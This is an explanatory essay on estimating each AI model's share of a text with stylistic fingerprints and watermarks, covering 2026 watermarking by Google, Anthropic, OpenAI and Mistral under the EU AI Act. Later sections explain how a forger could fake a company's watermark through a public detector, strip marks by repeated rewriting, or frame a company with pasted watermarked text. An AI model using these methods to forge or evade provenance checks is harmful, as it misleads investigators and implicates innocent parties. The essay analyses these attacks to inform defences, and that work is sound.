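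ATLAS can sometimes detect that a text came from a model it wasn't trained to recognize. Ko and colleagues took a version trained only on GPT, Claude and Gemini and checked whether any of its three adapted models fit a text better than the original unadapted model. They tested two other models with no reported training on those families' output, and none of the three fit better in 68 percent of texts from one and 75 percent from the other. But the same was true of at most 0.4 percent of texts from seven recent models by DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot. ATLAS would therefore miss a new source that resembles a known one.

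*Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) explains that the proportions of a mixture are generally not identifiable when one of its two distributions is unknown, so a verifier who leaves the unknown source's signature unspecified generally can't determine the exact shares. The verifier can still set an upper limit on a known source's share. If people use a word 10 times in 10,000 tokens and a collection contains it only 4 times in 10,000, people wrote at most 40 percent of the collection, because at that share their writing alone would account for every use of the word. This limit is only as reliable as the estimate of how often people use the word.

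### People who write like AI

Human writing varies in style. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, applied Liang and colleagues' method to journal abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For AI reference text, they had GPT-4o-mini rephrase abstracts from 2020. When they used one set of word frequencies for everyone, the estimated AI share averaged 4.4 percent across combinations of country and field, though the true share was presumably close to zero. In economics and management, the estimate averaged 17 percent.

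Using separate word frequencies for each country and field left the average about the same but reduced the standard deviation between groups from 5.2 to 1.6 points. A verifier should therefore use human reference text by similar writers on similar subjects. For a single document of unknown origin, the verifier may need to already know some of what they are trying to find out.

AI also changes how people write and speak. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that people have begun to copy AI phrasing in speech, and that some writers deliberately avoid words associated with it. They don't know which effect is stronger, but believe both are small compared with the effect of direct AI editing. Geng and colleagues note that newer models mostly no longer use "delve", a word that some researchers may also have started avoiding in late 2023. A fall in its frequency could mean less AI text, newer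 models or more authors avoiding the word.

### Evidence that needs no cooperation

Despite these problems, fingerprints can provide evidence where watermarks can't. Liang and colleagues stress that their method doesn't need the model's owner to do anything. A verifier can therefore study text from before a company introduced its watermark, or from open models whose users have switched the watermark off. Testing for a watermark also requires the key, while anyone with access to a model can collect reference text and measure its signature.

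Stylistic fingerprints might even divide the human share of a text among individual people. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 who had written 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 conference, and it named the right person for 55 percent of them. The reviews and their authors' names had never been public. But success depends on how much of a person's writing the model has seen. Opus 5.5 named the right person for fewer than 2 percent of texts by authors it reported as completely unfamiliar.

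False accusations are harder to rule out with style-based detection than with watermarks. Dao and colleagues point out that detectors trained on examples have no guaranteed false-positive rate. Observed rates can still be very low. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. It also flagged 0.5 percent of 812 newer news articles that another detector had classified as human-written, though models may have written some of those. Neither result guarantees a similar rate on a new kind of text.

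A verifier can compare stylistic evidence with watermark evidence. If a long passage reads like Claude's writing but has no detectable watermark under Claude's key, it may come from a model with a similar style, such as Kimi K3, or from an older version of Claude without a watermark. It may also be watermarked text that someone has since edited.

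## Could the watermarks in use in 2026 be combined?

By December 2026, at least four companies were watermarking some of their models' text: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. If each uses a separate key, the four watermarks are enough to separate the companies' text from one another's and from unmarked text. But a lot of AI text still carries no watermark, and a verifier would need scores from all four companies' detectors, most of which have restricted access.

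### Why companies began marking text

Companies are marking text mainly because of the European Union's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can recognize it as AI-generated. Models launched after 2 August 2026 had to comply from their first day, while systems already on the market had until 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). The Act doesn't prescribe a method. According to Adobe's *The AI Watermark Paradox*, it allows metadata, logging and fingerprints as well as watermarks.

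Anthropic signed a voluntary EU code of practice in July 2026 and counts about 190 signatories. OpenAI announced its support in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). In *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that Mistral signed the part on marking and detection by providers, and that the code requires both a watermark and signed metadata attached to files. The metadata disappears when someone copies text from a file into another document, so only the watermark can help to divide a pasted text among models.

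### Who marks what

| Company | Text it marks | Method | Who can test for the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's text | SynthID-Text | Requires Google's key |
| Anthropic | Text from supported Claude models, worldwide | A version of SynthID-Text | Eligible organizations and selected companies |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible EU users; text for software customers who opt in | textGrain | Approved researchers and expert organizations |
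| Mistral | Text from its Vibe app; text for software customers who opt in | Keyrings, a form of Gumbel-max | Anyone |

Anthropic seems to have the broadest coverage of the three companies that began watermarking in 2026. In early December, it listed 19 models with text watermarks, going back to Claude Opus 3. The watermarks also apply when customers use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the customer changes the temperature or similar settings.

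OpenAI took a narrower approach. On 5 October it announced that eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU would get the watermark over the following weeks. Customers who build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) could switch it on anywhere in the world, but it would be off by default (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). On 6 November the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) described the roll-out as under way.

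Mistral began marking on 2 December, the day the transition period ended. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* says marking is on by default in Vibe, but API customers have to turn it on. The company leaves source code unmarked because, as Cornelißen reports, it reads the European Commission's guidelines as exempting code.

### Keys identify services, not models

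In practice, a watermark key belongs to whoever runs the model, whereas the earlier examples gave each model its own key. *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata* (Williams, 2026) reports that Mistral's Vibe also marks text from other companies' models that it hosts. If Vibe uses the same keys for those models as for Mistral's own, a verifier can measure how much text came from Vibe but not how much came from each model.

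Conversely, one model's text can carry many keys. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies offering the same open model, each with its own key, so that a reader would have to consult 100 detectors. Even a verifier with access to all of them would get a poor estimate of the model's total share. With green lists like those in the earlier examples, each key's estimate has a standard error of about 6.3 percentage points in a 1,000-token document. Adding 100 independent estimates would give a standard error of 63 points, and a collection of 100,000 tokens would be needed to reduce it to 6.3.

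Mistral's method creates a smaller version of this problem. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* explains that the software picks one of several hidden sets of keys for each request, much as TextSeal switches between two keys. Someone who pastes together several replies may therefore combine text marked with different sets. If there were 16 sets and a verifier estimated a share for each, the sum of those estimates would have four times the standard error of a single estimate.

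### Text that remains unmarked

The largest gap is probably text from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The usual watermarks are part of the software that draws each token, so anyone who runs the model can leave them out. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) add that these watermarks depend on keeping the model's details secret, and propose a scheme for open models. Mistral has released watermarking software that hosts of open models could use, but the operators of an influence campaign have no reason to install it. The campaign that OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement mentioned locally deployed models, whose text would probably be counted as unmarked.

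Chinese rules don't close this gap. They require providers to put hidden labels, including the provider's name or code, in a file's metadata, according to Fan Xiaoli's 2026 article in the newspaper China Science Daily, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Text copied out of the file loses the label.

Companies that use watermarks also produce plenty of unmarked text, such as ChatGPT replies to users outside the EU, text for API customers who didn't opt in, and anything a model wrote before its provider started marking. A verifier with all four keys can therefore report only the minimum each company's models contributed, unless other evidence shows that the models' text was marked.

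### How textGrain works

Xiang Li, who led the 2025 study on estimating shares, is also lead author of textGrain's technical report. In the Chinese interview, he gives the example of a sentence about the weather in which "warm" and "cold" are equally likely to come next. Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 percent and the other half lower it to 30 percent, so the two words remain equally likely when averaged over all keys. With any one key the choice is still partly random, whereas in Gumbel-max the key and the preceding tokens completely determine the next token.

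The method's main setting, the entropy budget, limits how much of the model's freedom the key can use up. A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of 1 bit. A 70–30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the watermark in Li's example uses up 12 percent of the freedom.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee describe the mechanism in more detail. The software uses the key to divide the vocabulary into blocks and give each block random numbers. It then raises the probability of blocks with high numbers as far as the budget allows, and draws the token from the adjusted probabilities. The detector converts the number for each token's block into a score that, in unmarked text, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Like Aaronson's detector, it adds up −log(1 − score) over all the tokens.

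A verifier who had these totals and knew the watermark's strength could use the same mixing equations as before. If the strength were unknown, counting the lowest scores would not help as it does for Gumbel-max. In Li's example, the word that the key makes less likely appears in 30 percent of marked choices and 50 percent of unmarked ones. A verifier who assumed that all such words were unmarked would estimate the model's share at only 40 percent of its true value, so a share of 30 percent would look like 12 percent. This calculation applies to the simplified example, and no one seems to have tested share estimates on textGrain itself.

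### What OpenAI's tests imply for shares

Rijo and Fan Xiaoli report the following results from OpenAI, all at a target false-positive rate of 1 percent:

| Passage | Detected |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | about 95% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, no changes | 92% |
| Editing test, 10 percent of words replaced with synonyms | 66% |
| Editing test, 25 percent of words replaced with synonyms | 17% |

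Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has fewer ways to phrase things. OpenAI warns that strong results under ideal conditions don't guarantee reliable detection in everyday use.

We can convert these results into a rough standard error for a share if we assume that total scores are normally distributed and vary equally in marked and unmarked passages. A test with a 1 percent false-positive rate catches 95 percent of marked passages when their totals average about four standard deviations above those of unmarked text. The standard error of a share would then be about one quarter, or 25 percentage points, for a 400-token document, about 16 points at 1,000 tokens and about 5 points at 10,000. The green list in the earlier examples had a standard error of about 6 points at 1,000 tokens.

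By the same method, the editing results suggest that the average excess fell to about 73 percent of its original level after the lighter edit and 37 percent after the heavier one. Suppose ChatGPT wrote a whole document and someone then replaced a quarter of the words. A verifier who assumed the watermark was still at its original strength would estimate ChatGPT's share at about 37 percent, although 75 percent of its words remained.

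A better test might not help much with heavily edited text. In the earlier 10,000-token example, the best Gumbel-max test needed about 2.5 percent of the marks to survive. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's result for the basic form of textGrain implies that any test for it would need about 6 percent.

Mistral reports that its detector found 91 to 95 percent of watermarked 256-token passages at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The same conversion gives a standard error of about 11 points at 1,000 tokens. Mistral found that its method did better than SynthID-Text and textGrain, while OpenAI found that textGrain matched or beat the other methods OpenAI tested, including SynthID-Text. The two companies used different texts and settings, so the standard errors of 11 and 16 points don't show which watermark would measure shares better.

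### Why a yes or no is not enough

According to Fan Xiaoli, the companies' watermarks are incompatible, and each detector detects only text from its own company's models. A verifier would therefore have to use every detector. OpenAI's tool reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and Anthropic describes its test as answering "What is the likelihood this was partly written by Claude?", so neither gives a model's share of the text.

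In the 1,000-token example, models A, B and C wrote 40, 30 and 10 percent of the document. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the detectors would almost always detect A and B but would detect C only about 23 percent of the time, so the most likely result is yes for A and B and no for C. A document that was 30 percent A, 60 percent B and 10 percent unmarked would usually produce the same result.

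Mistral's detector calculates a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high as the document. This contains much more information. For a green list, 600 green tokens out of 1,000 have a p-value of about 1 in 7 billion. A verifier who knows the p-value and the number of tokens can work out that 600 were green and then calculate A's share. Mistral's detector uses a more complicated weighted score, but the same approach should work if the company also discloses the weights and the watermark's usual strength.

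Yes-or-no answers are sufficient for large collections if each post has a single source. Suppose an investigator submits 1,000 posts of 400 tokens each and OpenAI's detector flags 240. With OpenAI's figures for unedited psychology text, the estimated fraction of posts from its models is:

(0.24 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 24 percent

If the campaign's staff had replaced 10 percent of the words, the detection rate would be closer to 66 percent and the estimate would be 35 percent. The investigator therefore needs to know how heavily the operators edited the posts.

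With unlimited queries, a verifier could also recover the score for one document by adding unmarked text to it. In the 1,000-token example, A's text contributes about 100 more green tokens than chance. If the verifier made many padded versions of the document, each with different unmarked text, about half would still test positive under A's key at a total length of 7,400 tokens. From that length, the verifier could calculate the excess of 100 and then A's share of 40 percent.

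Companies restrict their detectors partly to prevent repeated queries. Li says someone with unrestricted access could keep rewriting a text until the detector no longer found the watermark. Aaronson, who wants more public access, told Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. Mistral's public detector appeared the same day.

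### What a joint verifier would need

Puccetti's study for the European Commission lists unified detection as one of five criteria for assessing watermarks. A joint verifier could be centralized, with one organization testing for every watermark, or decentralized, with each company running its own test and sending back the result. The requirements below come from the mixing equations.

To calculate shares centrally, the organization would need each company's key, tokenizer and scoring software. It would also need each watermark's average score in unmarked text and its strength in different kinds of writing, such as essays and legal prose. It could then measure all the shares without showing the document to the companies. But a dishonest employee, or anyone who stole the keys, could forge or remove every participating company's watermark.

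In a decentralized system, the companies could keep their keys. For each document, a company would return the total score, the number of tokens it scored, and the totals it would expect from unmarked and fully marked text of that length. The verifier needs all these numbers to calculate the share and its standard error. The companies would also have to agree on how to count tokens.

This arrangement would require the verifier to show the document to every company, which could be unacceptable for a confidential legal brief. The verifier would also have to trust each company's answer, even though a company accused of contributing to a harmful text would have a reason to report a low score. *DHMark* (2026) describes an existing system, PVMark, that could help. It uses a zero-knowledge proof to let a company prove that it ran its detector correctly without revealing the key. The proof wouldn't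 establish how strong the watermark is in the kind of text being checked. A company that overstated this strength would still get too low a share, so an independent body would need to measure the strength.

Neither arrangement could locate passages unless the verifier also received a score for each token. Those scores would make the shares more useful, but they would also let a forger see which words the watermark favours.

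### Forged watermarks

A forger can lead a verifier to credit a company with text its models didn't write by raising the text's score under that company's key. In a 1,000-token document written by a person, about 500 tokens are green under B's key. If the forger replaces 25 red tokens with green ones, the expected total rises to 525, and the verifier will estimate B's share at 10 percent. Each replacement can also change the following token's colour, but these changes cancel out on average. Because the replacements don't affect the expected green counts under the other keys, the 10 points come entirely out of the unmarked share.

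The forger has to know which replacements will be green, and a public detector can reveal this, especially if it returns scores. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) developed attacks of this kind and tested them on their own versions of watermarks in open models. They propose that a company use two keys, one for a public detector and one that stays private. A private test with both keys caught most of the forgeries that passed the public detector, even when the forgers adapted to this defence. A public detector did not make removing a watermark much easier.

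The same arrangement could check B's share of a text. If B's models wrote 10 percent of it, both keys should give estimates of about 10 percent. If someone forged B's watermark using the public detector, that detector's key should still give about 10 percent, but the other key should give about zero. But in a 1,000-token document, two green-list estimates often differ by 10 points by chance, because the standard error of their difference is about 9 points. The verifier would need a longer text or a stronger watermark to be confident that B's share was forged.

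Someone could add a genuine watermark to a misleading document without forging it. To implicate Anthropic, for example, they could ask Claude for a few harmless paragraphs and paste them into an otherwise human-written article. *DHMark* therefore concludes from its test only that a text contains watermark evidence authorized by a company, not that the company's model generated the whole document.

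### Searching the companies' records

A company that stored every response from its models could also search those records for passages that match a document. The search would locate the matching passages in the document, and the company could count the tokens in them. Predictable text would no longer be a problem, so the company could measure a model's share of code or of a list of prime numbers.

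If the company also stored prompts, the records would help separate writing from editing. If a person asked Claude to correct the grammar in an essay, the essay would appear in both the prompt and the response, so the company could count only the words that Claude changed. The prompt would also reveal whether someone had tried to frame a company by asking its model to repeat a text word for word. When text passes from one company's model to another's, the times of the two records would show which model produced it first.

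Such a system would have to keep private conversations, perhaps for years, and let investigators search them. Many people would object to that more strongly than to a watermark that doesn't identify users. A search for exact matches would miss paraphrases, while a looser search could match unrelated texts on the same subject. As with watermarks, the largest gap would be text that people generate with open models on their own computers, since nobody keeps central records of it.

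### What an approximate share could be used for

An investigator could use watermarks to estimate how much of a campaign's output came from each service that watermarks its text, and whether that changed over time. A few percentage points of error would matter little if one company's share had risen from 10 to 60 percent. A researcher assembling training data could check whether a collection contains much text from a particular service. Both would have enough text to reduce the random error, but an unknown amount of editing could still bias the result. For a single document, Fan Xiaoli recommends using a detected watermark only as a reason for a person to look more closely.

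Rules that limit the AI share of a document are harder to enforce. Suppose a court allows 10 percent AI text in legal briefs and wants at most a 1 percent chance of rejecting a brief exactly at the limit. With the green list from the earlier examples, the court could reject a 2,000-token brief only if the estimated AI share was above about 20 percent. With the standard error inferred from OpenAI's tests, the threshold would be about 36 percent, or higher if legal prose leaves the model less choice than psychology does. A low estimate wouldn't prove that the lawyer complied, because editing can remove the marks and an open model might have written the brief.

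The watermark may also flag uses of AI that such a rule doesn't prohibit. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that the Act exempts proofreading, but Claude's watermark may still flag a text that Claude only proofread. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press officers who ask Claude to clean up or translate their own press releases. A journal that permits translation but prohibits AI-written arguments couldn't use the share under Claude's key to decide whether an author broke the rule.

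Li told Fan Xiaoli that a watermark can't directly determine how much of a text came from AI rather than a person. This is consistent with his 2025 study, which estimates only the fraction of scores that carry a watermark.

Watermark shares are least suitable for dividing legal responsibility. Anthropic says that its watermark doesn't show who owns a text or who is legally responsible for it, and OpenAI's documents say the same about textGrain. Passages with the same number of tokens can differ greatly in importance, and Li notes that a watermark takes no account of meaning. If one company's model wrote 95 percent of a defamatory article and another's wrote 5 percent, the only false accusation might be in the 5 percent. A court would need to know who wrote the accusation, what the user had asked for, and who decided to publish it.
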